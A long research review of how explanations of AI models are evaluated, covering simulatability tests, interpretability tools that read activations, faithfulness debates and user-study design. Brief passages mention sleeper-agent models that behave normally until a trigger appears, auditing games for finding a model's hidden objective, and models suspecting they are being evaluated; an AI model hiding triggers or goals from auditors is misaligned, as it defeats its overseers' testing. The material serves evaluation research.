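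In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The model claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, although the code returns 2 to 11. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b". The original names had apparently led the model to assume a range without working through the arithmetic. An investigation like this costs about $1 to $2.

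Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured results of the edits, because many of CHIVE's written explanations probably miss part of the cause. From each investigation they take up to four claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. A claim is true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was 15 points or less. They discard edits with effects in between. The false claims are hard to reject because they were hypotheses that the agent had considered worth testing.

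The test then asks whether interpretability tools help a simulator distinguish true claims from false ones. The simulator, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the conversation and a claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In the baseline condition it has nothing else. In the other conditions it can also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes the text. There were three such tools:

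- **Activation oracles** are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- **Natural-language autoencoders** produce a written description of a given activation.
- **Sparse autoencoders** list the most active features at a chosen point in the text, each with a short label.

None of the three tools improved on reading the conversation alone. The result was the same for two target models and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Claude as the simulator. Karvonen and colleagues rewrote the prompts, and had another AI system, Claude Fable 5, optimise the prompts and settings overnight, but neither attempt helped. Members of the team had helped develop activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

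The simulator did use the tools. Their output sometimes corrected a prediction, but equally often it lacked the relevant information or was misleading. The tools usually detected both the behaviour and the part of the prompt claimed to cause it, but not the causal link between them. Among claims whose edit changed the behaviour, the descriptions from natural-language autoencoders explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6%.

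Similar tools had clearly helped in auditing games, such as the one in which teams searched for a language model's hidden objective. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to how researchers create the behaviour in those games, which is by training a model narrowly on a secret, such as a word it must never reveal. The secret then shows up in the activations although it appears nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor can find it by looking for something that doesn't belong. In an ordinary conversation, the cause of a behaviour is something already in the prompt, like the names "max" and "min", so nothing stands out. If this is right, success in finding planted behaviours is weak evidence that a tool will explain natural ones.

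Karvonen and colleagues note three limits to their null result. The test is only a proxy for harder questions, such as whether a model privately suspected it was being evaluated, because anyone who can edit the prompt could answer the test's questions by running the experiment. The simulators could read the activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment. Nobody knows the best possible score, since some effects may be unpredictable from any reading of the model.

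Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict the results of edits to their own prompts. The training transferred to new conversations and to a different kind of test. To look for the self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues had reported, they then trained each of two small models on data about itself and on data about the other. Models trained on the other's behaviour predicted it as well as the other model did. This doesn't directly conflict with the earlier result, because Mayne and colleagues compared explanations as the models wrote them, while Karvonen and colleagues compared models after training. Still, the evidence for self-knowledge remains thin. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write open-ended explanations, the explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The choice of simulator can therefore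 determine whether an explanation appears to help.

### When the simulator solves the task itself

In September 2026, Poché and colleagues published a critique of automated simulatability, including *ConSim*, which Poché had led. They repeated its main experiment with newer simulators and more kinds of explanation, and largely reproduced its ranking of methods. They then investigated why explanations made so little difference when the simulator could see the real class names.

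Their main evidence comes from prompts that contained only the task description and the class names, with no explanation or examples of the model's outputs. The simulator still predicted the model's output correctly more than 70% of the time on several datasets. The test sets contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, so a simulator that always gave the true label would have scored 50%.

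If half the test cases are ones the model got right and half are ones it got wrong, a simulator that scores 70% must match at least 40% of the model's mistakes. Matching every correct output gives it only 50 points, so the other 20 must come from the mistakes. Two programs can make the same mistake independently, for example when a sarcastic review misleads both. Balancing the test set, as Hase and Bansal did, therefore doesn't fully prevent a simulator from scoring well through its own skill at the task.

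Poché and colleagues call their explanation the shortcut hypothesis. Classifying a text is easier for a language model than working out how another model would classify it, so the simulator mostly does the former, and explanations change its predictions only slightly. Other results fit this account:

- **Similar predictions.** Simulators mostly made the same predictions whatever the prompt contained. On a set of film reviews, they gave the true label almost every time.
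- **Irrelevant concepts.** One method explained the class "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", and another with "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both led to the same average accuracy, 71.2%, on biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons.
- **Harder tasks.** Explanations helped most when the classes were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, and the simulator could not rely on its own judgement.
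- **Direct instructions.** Telling the simulator explicitly that its job was to imitate another model generally lowered its score.

These findings don't prove that simulators ignore explanations, since three of the four did slightly better with them and some of the gains were statistically significant. The explanations may also have contained little useful information. But three quite different kinds of explanation all produced only small gains, and Poché and colleagues think a fault in the test is a more plausible cause than three separate failures.

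ConSim's remedy was to hide the class names, but this causes the opposite problem. Poché and colleagues created a deliberately useless explanation that contains only the name of the class the model chose. With real class names, it is redundant, because it pairs the output "surgeon" with the concept "surgeon". With neutral labels, it reveals that Class_0 means "surgeon", which is the information the simulator needs. This explanation beat every real method in the tests with neutral labels, although it contains nothing about how the model reaches its decisions. Removing class names from the explanations would not be enough, because words such as "scalpel" would give the same information.

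A simulator that relies on its own judgement makes good explanations look useless, while neutral labels can make empty ones look excellent. Subtracting a baseline, as Mayne and colleagues do, removes the credit a simulator gets for its own skill but can't recover information that it ignored. Poché and colleagues make five recommendations:

- Include more of the model's errors in the test set, since these are where its behaviour differs from that of a competent classifier.
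- Include an explanation that only leaks the label, and distrust any ranking in which it does well.
- Use several simulators, prefer stronger ones and report the results for each.
- Repeat the experiment with enough random samples, and report the size of each effect as well as its statistical significance.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that a language model can't already solve.

Their own simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Larger models might make more use of explanations, but they might also be better at solving the task directly, which would strengthen the shortcut.

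Even if researchers follow all five recommendations, a simulator may not predict what people would do. The language model in Hong and Roth's experiment agreed with student volunteers on only about 60% of items, but a simulator could disagree with people on many items and still identify the same best method, as the SimEvals agents did. Researchers can check whether a simulator ranks methods as people do by giving people a small sample of the same items, with two or three of the methods that the simulator ranked highest and lowest.

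## What a correct prediction shows about understanding

Poché and colleagues showed that a simulator can score well without using the explanation. Suppose a study ruled out every such shortcut and people still predicted a model better with its explanations than without them. Researchers disagree about what that would prove. Mayne and colleagues would count it as evidence that the explanations are faithful. Hong and Roth use simulatability to measure only how useful explanations are. Others doubt that any test based on outputs can show how a model works inside.

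### Prediction as the mark of a faithful explanation

Mayne and colleagues argue that anyone who reads a faithful explanation should become better at predicting what the model does with similar inputs. The argument needs three premises:

1. A faithful explanation gives the criteria the model used to reach its answer.
2. The model uses the same criteria on similar inputs.
3. The observer can understand those criteria and apply them.

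They compare a model's written explanation to the simple formula that LIME fits to a network's behaviour near one input. The formula is good if its outputs match the network's near that input, and they judge the written explanation by the same standard.

Observers cannot always apply a faithful explanation. Chen and colleagues point out that a network's raw weights are perfectly faithful, because anyone who ran them would reproduce the model exactly, yet nobody can read them. The results of Mayne and colleagues show a milder version of this problem. For the Qwen 3 models, the explanations written for users helped simulators more than the full reasoning did, although the reasoning was over five times as long (an average of 722 words versus 135). Simulators may have struggled to find the criteria in the longer text. A low gain can therefore mean that an explanation is unfaithful or only that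 it is hard to use.

Inferring that an explanation is faithful because it improves predictions assumes that an unfaithful explanation would not have improved them as much. The experiment with swapped explanations casts doubt on this, since most of the gain remained when a different model had written the explanation. The small part of the gain that disappeared is better evidence of faithfulness. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised her short time at the company, while Claude listed her low pay, junior position, age and education. The two models gave different answers for a similar employee with more education and longer service. All five simulators predicted correctly from the model's own explanation and wrongly from the other model's. Both explanations sounded sensible, so plausibility cannot account for the difference.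 But this is a single chosen example, and the average advantage of a model's own explanation was only a few percentage points.

Mayne and colleagues prefer this approach to older tests of faithfulness, which often plant a misleading cue in the prompt and check whether the model mentions it. Newer models follow such cues less often, so the older tests have fewer cases to measure.

### Does the warning about user performance apply?

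Jacovi and Goldberg set out rules to keep tests of faithfulness from becoming tests of plausibility. Under these rules, researchers should not ask people to judge whether an explanation is faithful, or treat better performance by users as a sign of faithfulness. They also should not score explanations against labels that people provided, because explanations of wrong outputs need the same scrutiny as explanations of right ones.

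A thought experiment supports the last rule. A system explains a model's output by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random meaningful words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking explanations and reject the odd ones, so they make better decisions. Yet every explanation is false, because the highlighted words and marks played no part in producing the output.

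Simulation tests avoid most of this objection. The researcher scores participants' predictions against the model's real outputs, whether or not those outputs are correct, instead of asking participants to rate the explanation. Balancing the test items limits the credit participants get for guessing the true label. Jacovi and Goldberg mention forward simulation as a way to measure fidelity, the degree to which an explanation reproduces the model's decisions. Their warning about performance concerns people doing their own task with a model's help.

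However, with a small change, the thought experiment also counts against simulation tests. Suppose the system has secretly run the model on slightly edited versions of each text. It highlights meaningful words if the output stays the same and punctuation if the output changes. Participants who see a few examples with the results could learn this code and predict the model's behaviour well. The explanations would contain information about that behaviour, but they would still be wrong about what caused the output.

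A test can help stop participants from using an explanation as a code for the model's output by asking them to predict only what the explanation logically implies, as Chen and colleagues did. Without such a control, a simulation gain shows that an explanation is informative, but not that it is true.

### Two loan models with the same outputs

Even if people use an explanation as intended, researchers can only compare their predictions with the model's outputs. Suppose the bank has two loan models. The formula model calculates a score and approves anyone who reaches 60. The table model does no arithmetic and instead stores a row for every combination of debt ratio from 0% to 100%, late payments from 0 to 10 and account age from 0 to 50 years, all in whole numbers. That makes 101 × 11 × 51 = 56,661 rows, each containing the formula model's answer.

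Both models refuse applicant A. Suppose both come with the same explanation, that two late payments and a high debt ratio outweighed four years of history. This is faithful to the formula model but false of the table model, which doesn't weigh factors at all. Any simulation test on applicants from the table would still give both explanations the same score, however many people take part, because the score depends only on the participants' predictions and the model's outputs. The outputs are identical, and participants have the same information in both cases, so they have no reason to predict differently.

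Jacovi and Goldberg identified an assumption in much of the work on faithfulness that would make this harmless. It holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They did not defend the assumption and left the debate about it to later work. The loan models contradict it, unless "reasoning process" means only a pattern of outputs. The assumption also implies that an explanation method is unfaithful if it explains two models that make the same predictions differently, so a method that correctly revealed a formula in one loan model and a table in the other would count as unfaithful.

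Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, object to the assumption on practical grounds. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, so it is unclear what "the same predictions" means. They also cite evidence that models with comparable predictive performance can produce substantially different explanations. This evidence is weaker support, because two models can be equally accurate and still disagree on many inputs.

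In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that output-based tests in general measure self-consistency, or whether a model "keeps its story straight". They say a test of faithfulness would have to examine the model's inner workings, much as a lie detector uses signals such as blood pressure that a person cannot easily suppress.

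Siegel, Camburu and colleagues reply in *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) that changing an input does reveal something about a model's reasoning. If the output changes, the reasoning depends on that input in that context, and researchers can check whether the explanation mentions it. In both loan models, one fewer late payment turns applicant A's refusal into an approval, so both decisions depend on late payments. Changing inputs therefore shows what an output depends on, but not how the model produces it. Siegel and colleagues add that looking inside a model does not guarantee a robust test, and that researchers may need both kinds of test.

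The bank's choice of model makes no difference to applicant A, but it matters for an applicant whom nobody has tested. Suppose the table model approves anyone it cannot find. An applicant with a debt ratio of 40%, 11 late payments and four years of history scores 100 − 40 − 165 + 20 = −85, so the formula model refuses. The table has no row for 11 late payments, so the table model approves. Someone who had predicted thousands of past decisions perfectly would confidently expect a refusal, but someone who had seen the table would have known to check how the model treats applicants missing from it.

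Rare exceptions cause the same problem within the tested range. If a model departs from its usual rule on one input in 1,000, a test with 200 random inputs has about an 82% chance of missing every exception (0.999²⁰⁰). Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 inputs, which is easy with a simulator but expensive with people. Random inputs are also unlikely to reveal an exception that someone has deliberately hidden. Parcalabescu and Frank cite sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a particular trigger appears. A sleeper agent could pass every test that does not contain its trigger.

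### Near and distant test inputs

No test covers every input, so the result depends on which inputs the researchers choose. Mayne and colleagues describe three common mistakes. The smallest edits change one feature at a time, so they cannot test whether an explanation captures how features work together. Automatic edits can produce impossible cases, such as a breast cancer patient in her thirties who went through menopause at 40 or later. Inputs that differ too much from the original end up testing whether the model and the person predicting it know the same facts.

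They illustrate the last mistake with an example from the instructions Chen and colleagues gave to language models. A model is asked whether a bee hummingbird could balance a scale with a pea on the other side. It answers no, because the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1 gram. The follow-up question is whether a pea could balance a dollar bill, and the suggested prediction is that the model will answer yes, because a bill also weighs about 1 gram. But the explanation does not mention dollar bills. If the model put a bill's weight at 3 grams, it would answer no by the same reasoning, and the test would count this against the explanation.

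Chen and colleagues knew that a model may lack background information that readers use to interpret its explanation. If a model's explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks, but the model has not learned that pigs are omnivores, it can deny that pigs use chopsticks without contradicting itself. They still told annotators to fill gaps with human knowledge, because checking the model's background information for every question would take too long. This is reasonable for testing whether an explanation would mislead ordinary readers, who have only their own knowledge to rely on, but it is a poor test of whether the explanation was faithful.

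Inputs that are close to the original have the opposite problem, because people can score well by repeating the model's first answer. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, though, simulators without explanations wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the model's answer stayed the same. With explanations, they did so in 12% to 20% of those cases. Mayne and colleagues think the explanations corrected a bias in the simulators.

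That correction could account for much of the gain. Suppose the models kept their answers on 70% of the edited inputs. For the simulator Qwen3-32B, false expectations of change fell by 18.4 points, which would add 0.7 × 18.4 ≈ 12.9 points to its overall accuracy. Its actual gain was 11.9 points, so it would have become slightly worse at predicting real changes. For Gemini 3 Flash, the same calculation accounts for 3.8 points of a 4.8-point gain. An explanation might produce this effect by making the first answer seem well founded, even if it doesn't give the model's true criteria. Mayne and colleagues balanced the true labels of the inputs, which does not ensure that the model's answer changes half the time. Hase and Bansal balanced the changes in the model's output. Reporting accuracy separately for changed and unchanged answers would also reveal the problem.

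No single distance between the original input and the changed one suits every purpose. When Mayne and colleagues allowed up to one, three or five features to differ, the normalised gain for Qwen3-32B's explanations fell with each step. Chen and colleagues argue that a model's users and developers should decide which inputs matter to them. A refused applicant cares about small changes to her own record, while a regulator looking for discrimination would want to vary race or sex, even if the explanation mentions neither. In one income prediction, Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanation did not mention race or marital status, but the model's answer changed when those features did, so only a test that varied them could have found the omission. Across the income dataset, however, changing race, sex or age did not make misleading explanations more common.

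### Models that outperform people

If interpretability means predictability, a model that outperforms people however much explanation they receive can't be fully interpretable to them. Suppose a chess player could use explanations to predict every move a program would make. She could then play as well as the program by choosing the moves she predicted. If the program still beats her, she must be failing to predict some of its moves. A program that beats every player, however much explanation they receive, must therefore be partly unpredictable to all of them.

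Whether a failed prediction matters depends on what people need to understand. Suppose a model states that 8,051 = 83 × 97. Few people could have predicted this answer, but anyone can multiply the factors and see why it is right, without knowing how the model found them. Their failure to predict it shows a gap in their understanding of the model, not of the answer. Understanding the answer may be enough for a user, but someone who has to foresee the model's mistakes needs to understand the model.

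People can also predict some of what a model does even when it is better than they are at the task. In counterfactual simulation, they start with the model's answer to the original input, so they do not need the skill to produce it. A doctor who would have missed a diagnosis could still learn that the model would withdraw it if one test result were normal. When people cannot do the task, a correct prediction is also better evidence that they learned something about the model, because they cannot score well by working out the right answer themselves.

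There is little evidence on whether better models are harder to predict. Chen and colleagues compared StrategyQA with a task in which the models chose which of two replies to a post people had preferred. The models were less accurate on the preference task than on StrategyQA (67% against 76%), but simulation precision was higher (89% against 80%). Models can therefore be easier to predict on a task they do worse. Chen and colleagues suspect that the complexity of a model's decision process matters more than its accuracy. But GPT-4 replaced the human annotators on the preference task, and the comparison has no baseline without explanations. Neither task tested a model that was better than people.

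When people cannot predict a model's correct answer, that counts against an explanation that implied a different answer. If the explanation did not cover the case, their failure to predict the answer shows only a limit on where the explanation is useful.

### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

Herrewijnen and colleagues argued in July 2026 that researchers should also judge the explanations language models give of their own answers by whether people can act on them. They describe these explanations as highly plausible, questionably faithful and potentially highly actionable. They doubt that the explanations are faithful partly because, they say, a model has no access to the process that produced its output, and partly because asking for an explanation can change the answer. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for models explaining themselves, so the claim that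 models have no such access is stronger than the evidence allows.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that people treat a model's explanation as an argument to evaluate. For example, a model could present the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. The explanation does not have to be faithful if the doctor can check the evidence herself. But they also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and that actionability complements faithfulness but does not replace it.

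These two positions are compatible only if the kind of action matters. The doctor can safely use a good argument that had no effect on the model's output. A refused loan applicant who is told that her income was too low can't safely act on that explanation, because the loan model has no income input. She could get a better-paid job, apply again and be refused again. She needs to know what would change the model's decision, and counterfactual simulation tests for that knowledge. Herrewijnen and colleagues leave simulatability out of their discussion because they consider it rooted in faithfulness and plausibility, but for the applicant it is the closest available measure of whether an explanation is actionable.

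Their proposal has not yet been tested, and they say they offer no implementation or experiment. In earlier experiments, people who saw explanations often did no better than people who saw only the model's output, which gives little reason for optimism about explanations in general.

The positions differ in what they would accept as evidence:

| Position | Would accept | Would not accept |
|---|---|---|
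| Mayne and colleagues | A simulation gain on realistic, related inputs, with a further advantage over another model's explanations | Prediction accuracy without a baseline |
| Jacovi and Goldberg | A graded measure of how well explanations match a model's reasoning, for a given task or range of inputs | People's ratings, human labels or users' success at their own task |
| Parcalabescu and Frank | Tests that examine the model's inner workings | Consistent outputs alone |
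| Siegel and colleagues | Evidence that explanations mention the inputs that change the output, possibly combined with internal tests | The assumption that an internal test is robust because it is internal |
| Herrewijnen and colleagues | Experiments in which explanations improve people's decisions, or help non-experts judge when to trust a model | Plausibility or faithfulness measured in isolation |

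One experiment could address several of these demands. Researchers could train two models to give the same outputs by different routes, as with the formula and the table, and then check whether an explanation method distinguishes them. Because they would know how each model worked, they could judge which explanations were faithful without relying on anyone's opinion. They could then give people the explanations and test their predictions on inputs where the two models do diverge. A good result would still need confirmation on models not built for the experiment because, as Karvonen and colleagues found, success with planted behaviour may not carry over to ordinary conversations.

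## Combining verbal reports with scores in one study

Researchers can't tell from a prediction score how a participant reached her answers, or from ten transcripts how common a misreading is, so some collect both. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* counts 31 studies that mixed qualitative and quantitative evidence, such as an interview and a rating scale, 41 that used only quantitative measures, and 10 that used only qualitative ones. The mixed studies examined almost seven properties on average, and the quantitative studies about four. Examining more properties takes more of each participant's time and doesn't mean the researchers measured any of them well.

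Researchers can record verbal reports before, during or after an experiment. The timing determines whether they can use the reports to correct the experiment or the experiment to correct the reports.

### Talk first, then test

In a design often called exploratory sequential, researchers watch and listen to a few people using the system, then test what they noticed on a larger group. What people say can reveal problems that nobody had thought to measure, such as the oncologists' belief that a risk score came from two patients. But with only a few sessions, researchers may miss the most common difficulty and design the experiment to measure a minor one.

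*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) used this design to study data scientists. The researchers first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their daily work. Six problems came up, including missing values that someone had filled in badly and duplicate names for the same category. The researchers then planted these problems in a public income dataset. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the people earning over $50,000 to 38, the average age in the data, which made the model's predictions jump at 38.

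Eleven other data scientists explored the data and a trained model with one of two interpretability tools. Six used a GAM, whose charts show each input's separate effect, and five used SHAP charts. On average they noticed about two and a half of the six problems. Only four questioned the jump at 38, although the researchers had asked about the relationship between age and income. Yet the participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant noticed the jump and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Another trusted SHAP because it was publicly available and so "must be doing something right".

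These remarks suggested that people might trust a model simply because it came with charts. Kaur and colleagues tested this in a survey of 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw false charts, with the feature names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable than those who saw the real charts, which suggests that the charts' presence did not fully account for their trust. But they were no less confident in the explanations, and they rated the model about as ready for release. Across the survey, roughly two thirds of participants gave the model a favourable rating for release.

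The survey's open questions showed that people understood little of what they were rating. When asked what the score on the charts represented, 5.6% described it accurately for the chart of a single prediction and 1.9% for the other two kinds of chart. About half misunderstood it completely.

Neither stage had a group without a tool, so the study shows that data scientists misread these charts and missed planted faults, but it does not show that the charts made them less careful than they would have been with the data alone.

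### Test first, then ask why

Researchers can also run the experiment first and then use think-aloud sessions to explain its result, a design known as explanatory sequential. This lets them focus the sessions on the result that needs explaining. But the think-aloud participants may behave differently from the people in the experiment, and their remarks would then not explain its result.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain share of each plate's nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four plates it considered similar or listed the ingredients it had recognised.

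In the first experiment, 183 online workers did a proxy task in which they saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's decision. In the second, 102 workers judged the food themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation. The table compares people who saw both kinds of explanation. "Correct" means matching the AI in the first column of results and being right about the food in the second.

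| | Predicting the AI | Judging the food |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred similar plates | 62% | 37% |
| Preferred ingredient list | 38% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI erred, similar plates | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI erred, ingredient list | 41% | 48% |

People's preference reversed between the two tasks. When they judged the food, they preferred the ingredient list and trusted it more, but caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with it. A designer who relied on those ratings would have chosen the worse explanation. Prediction scores from the proxy task would not have helped the designer choose, since accuracy was 64% with both explanations. Preferences from the proxy task did favour the better explanation, but nobody could have known that without running the second experiment.

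The two tasks also differed in pay ($2 and $5) and slightly in the wording of the explanations, so the tasks themselves may not account for the whole reversal. The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, because Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

Buçinca and colleagues then asked 11 people, mainly graduate students, to think aloud while judging the food, to find out why people's preferences had not matched their performance. Eight of the 11 preferred the similar plates, which matched the proxy task but contradicted the experiment that the think-aloud sessions were meant to explain. If 37% of people preferred similar plates, eight or more out of 11 would do so about 2% of the time. The researchers suspect that speaking made people examine the explanations more closely, much as the proxy task had. The students may also have differed from the online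 workers. Testing a group of students working in silence would have separated the two causes.

### Both at once

In a convergent design, the same people produce scores and remarks in the same session, so researchers can match each remark to the decision it accompanied. But talking may alter the decisions, and coding transcripts takes so long that samples stay small.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, recorded 26 people, most experienced with machine learning. Half judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed professions from short biographies. Everyone first decided 16 cases alone and in silence, then decided them again while thinking aloud, this time with a model's prediction and an explanation. The explanation was a set of LIME feature weights for eight cases and, for the other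 eight, the two most similar cases from the training data, each with the model's prediction and the true answer.

| | Income | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alone | 61% | 60% |
| Correct with feature weights | 61% | 64% |
| Correct with similar cases | 71% | 71% |
| Correct when the model erred, feature weights | 18% | 23% |
| Correct when the model erred, similar cases | 38% | 49% |

Two researchers coded what happened in each decision without knowing whether it was correct, and added the outcomes afterwards. A coder who knows that a decision was wrong may read bad reasoning into an innocent remark. The coded remarks suggest why similar cases worked better. If the model had been wrong about both similar cases, participants took this as a warning and looked for reasons to reject its prediction. This happened in 23 decisions, and the model was wrong in all of them. Participants reached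 the right answer in 20.

Feature weights were much less effective at warning participants about the model's errors. In the income task, participants who saw the weights switched from a correct first answer to the model's wrong one eight times. In five of those cases, they said they had no strong view of their own and deferred to the model. One participant in the biography task complained that the highlighted words made them "think less".

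Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory, and the study's design limits them further. Nobody saw the model's prediction without an explanation, so the harm when the model was wrong may come from its prediction rather than the weights. The comparison with people deciding alone also mixes the effect of the model with the effects of practice and thinking aloud. The comparison between the two explanations is fairer because people thought aloud during both.

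People who were shown similar cases did better than either they or the model did alone, but that result depends on how many of the model's mistakes the researchers included. The model was wrong on six of each participant's 16 cases, so its accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 81% on ordinary income data and 75% on ordinary biographies. If people behaved the same way at those higher rates, they would score about 81% and 76%, almost the same as the model alone.

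Eleven of the 26 participants preferred feature weights and ten preferred similar cases. Seven of the 11 who preferred weights had done better with similar cases. *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly's report on a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, recommends measuring both how well people think they understand a system and how well they actually understand it, because a mismatch leads them to rely on it too much or too little.

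Two recent studies collect people's reasons in writing or from a list, which takes less work than transcribing speech. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants learned to predict how a simulated AI would sort line charts into two classes, with a heat map over each chart. They made 20 predictions with feedback and 20 without, then rated their experience and answered open questions. Since the researchers had fixed the AI's output for each chart in advance, they could compare what people wrote about the AI with how it worked. However, participants wrote their answers after all 40 predictions, when they probably no longer remembered individual cases clearly.

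*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a fact-checking experiment in which participants judged claims with an AI's verdict and its stated certainty. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. After each decision, participants marked what they had relied on, such as the verdict, the explanation, the evidence or their own knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson's objection applies here, because people may not know what influenced them, but their decisions can be compared with those of the group without explanations. If people say they relied on the explanation but decide as that group does, the explanation probably changed little.

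### An invented comparison of two loan explanations

Suppose the bank tests two explanations of its loan model. For applicant A, the first lists the contributions: −40 for the debt ratio, −30 for late payments and +20 for account age. The second is a paragraph: "This applicant has missed payments and already borrows heavily, so another loan would be risky." Each explanation goes to 40 people, who study a few cases and then predict the model's decision on ten new applicants while thinking aloud. The results below are invented.

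| | Contributions | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 68% (272 of 400) | 69% (276 of 400) |
| Average time per prediction | 31 s | 26 s |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| People unsure where the cut-off lies | 24 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| People who said the reasons were what a bank would care about | 6 of 40 | 27 of 40 |

From the scores alone, the paragraph looks slightly better, because people using it are faster, more confident and equally accurate. Their remarks show that the two groups made mistakes for different reasons.

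Applicant D has the same two late payments and four years of history as A but a debt ratio of 30%. A participant who studied the contributions can work out that D's score is ten points higher than A's. She doesn't know that the model approves at 60, so she guesses and reports low confidence. A participant who read the paragraph says, "Two missed payments, no bank would take that," and confidently predicts a refusal, but the model approves. This participant used her own idea of a sensible bank, which matches the model's decisions on easy cases but fails near the cut-off.

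The remarks can also help explain why confidence differs within a group. Suppose the 27 paragraph readers who spoke of what a bank would care about averaged 4.4 for confidence and 68% for accuracy, while the other 13 averaged 3.4 and 71%. The more confident readers would then mainly be those who found the explanation plausible, and they were no more accurate than the rest. This is only an association, since confident people might be readier to make such remarks. The bank could test whether the plausible wording raises confidence by giving a third group the same paragraph without "so another loan would be risky".

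Researchers can also use the remarks to find an improvement that they would not find from the scores. Adding the cut-off to the list of contributions might raise both confidence and accuracy, whereas a smoother paragraph would probably raise only confidence.

### How many answers a study needs

The invented study can't establish that accuracy was equal. Researchers plan a sample by choosing the smallest difference worth finding and the power they want, which is the chance of getting a significant result if that difference is real. For 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, the number of independent answers needed in each group is approximately

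answers per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. Detecting a rise from 65% to 70% requires 7.85 × (0.2275 + 0.21) / 0.0025, or about 1,370 answers per group. Detecting a rise from 65% to 75% requires about 330, because doubling the difference cuts the number needed to roughly a quarter. With 400 answers per group, the bank's study could reliably detect only differences of about nine percentage points or more.

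Differences in confidence are much easier to detect than differences in accuracy. If people's average ratings vary with a standard deviation of one point, 20 people per group are enough to detect the invented difference of 0.9. A study large enough to detect a difference in confidence can therefore be far too small to detect one in accuracy. This may partly explain findings that explanations raise confidence but not accuracy, such as Hong and Roth's with 28 volunteers.

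Answers from one person also resemble each other, because some people are simply better at the task. The required number of answers therefore grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (answers per person − 1) × correlation between one person's answers

With 20 answers each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so a study of the five-point rise needs about 200 people per group, not the 69 it would need if answers were uncorrelated. Even if each person answers hundreds of questions, the study still needs about 140 per group. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), which tested how well people predict a model from rules or from weights, set a minimum of 20 people per condition. At a correlation of 0.1, two groups of that size could reliably reveal only differences of 13 points or more.

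Ignoring the correlation between answers from the same person makes results look more certain than they are. Buçinca and colleagues reported that people who saw explanations judged the food correctly 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people who saw only the AI's recommendations (p = 0.02). The 84 people gave 24 answers each, or 2,016 in total. The reported statistics show that the test treated every answer as independent. If answers from the same person had a correlation of only 0.05, the p-value would rise to about 0.13.

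Think-aloud studies need a different calculation, because they look for problems instead of estimating averages. The chance that at least one of n people shows a problem affecting a share p of users is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *Show me the evidence* includes think-aloud sessions with five people. With five people, that chance is 83% for a problem that affects three users in ten and 41% for one that affects one in ten. A study that starts with so few people can find common problems but will probably miss many rarer ones.

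### Who takes part

Few explanation papers test with people, and fewer still with experts. Nauta and colleagues surveyed conference papers in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) and found that the share with user studies stayed at around 20% from 2014 to 2020, while the share with any kind of numerical evaluation rose slightly. Only 23% of the user studies involved experts in the relevant field, so about one paper in twenty tested with experts.

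Naveed, Stevens and Kern (2024), in *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)*, found that studies commonly recruit people from online panels in place of the intended users. Suh and colleagues found many studies that used college students, and some with only two or three experts. Many papers did not disclose the participants' expertise or their relationship to the researchers, so some researchers may have tested their own methods on colleagues. Hong and Roth's volunteers were generally interested in AI research, so the results may not apply to people who rarely use a chatbot.

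Online panels make larger samples affordable, but participants tend to be less attentive. For *Rules or Weights?*, the researchers recruited 340 people and excluded another 300 who failed a simple comprehension check. The results therefore describe people who can follow the instructions, which is reasonable for a laboratory question but could make an explanation meant for the general public look better than it is.

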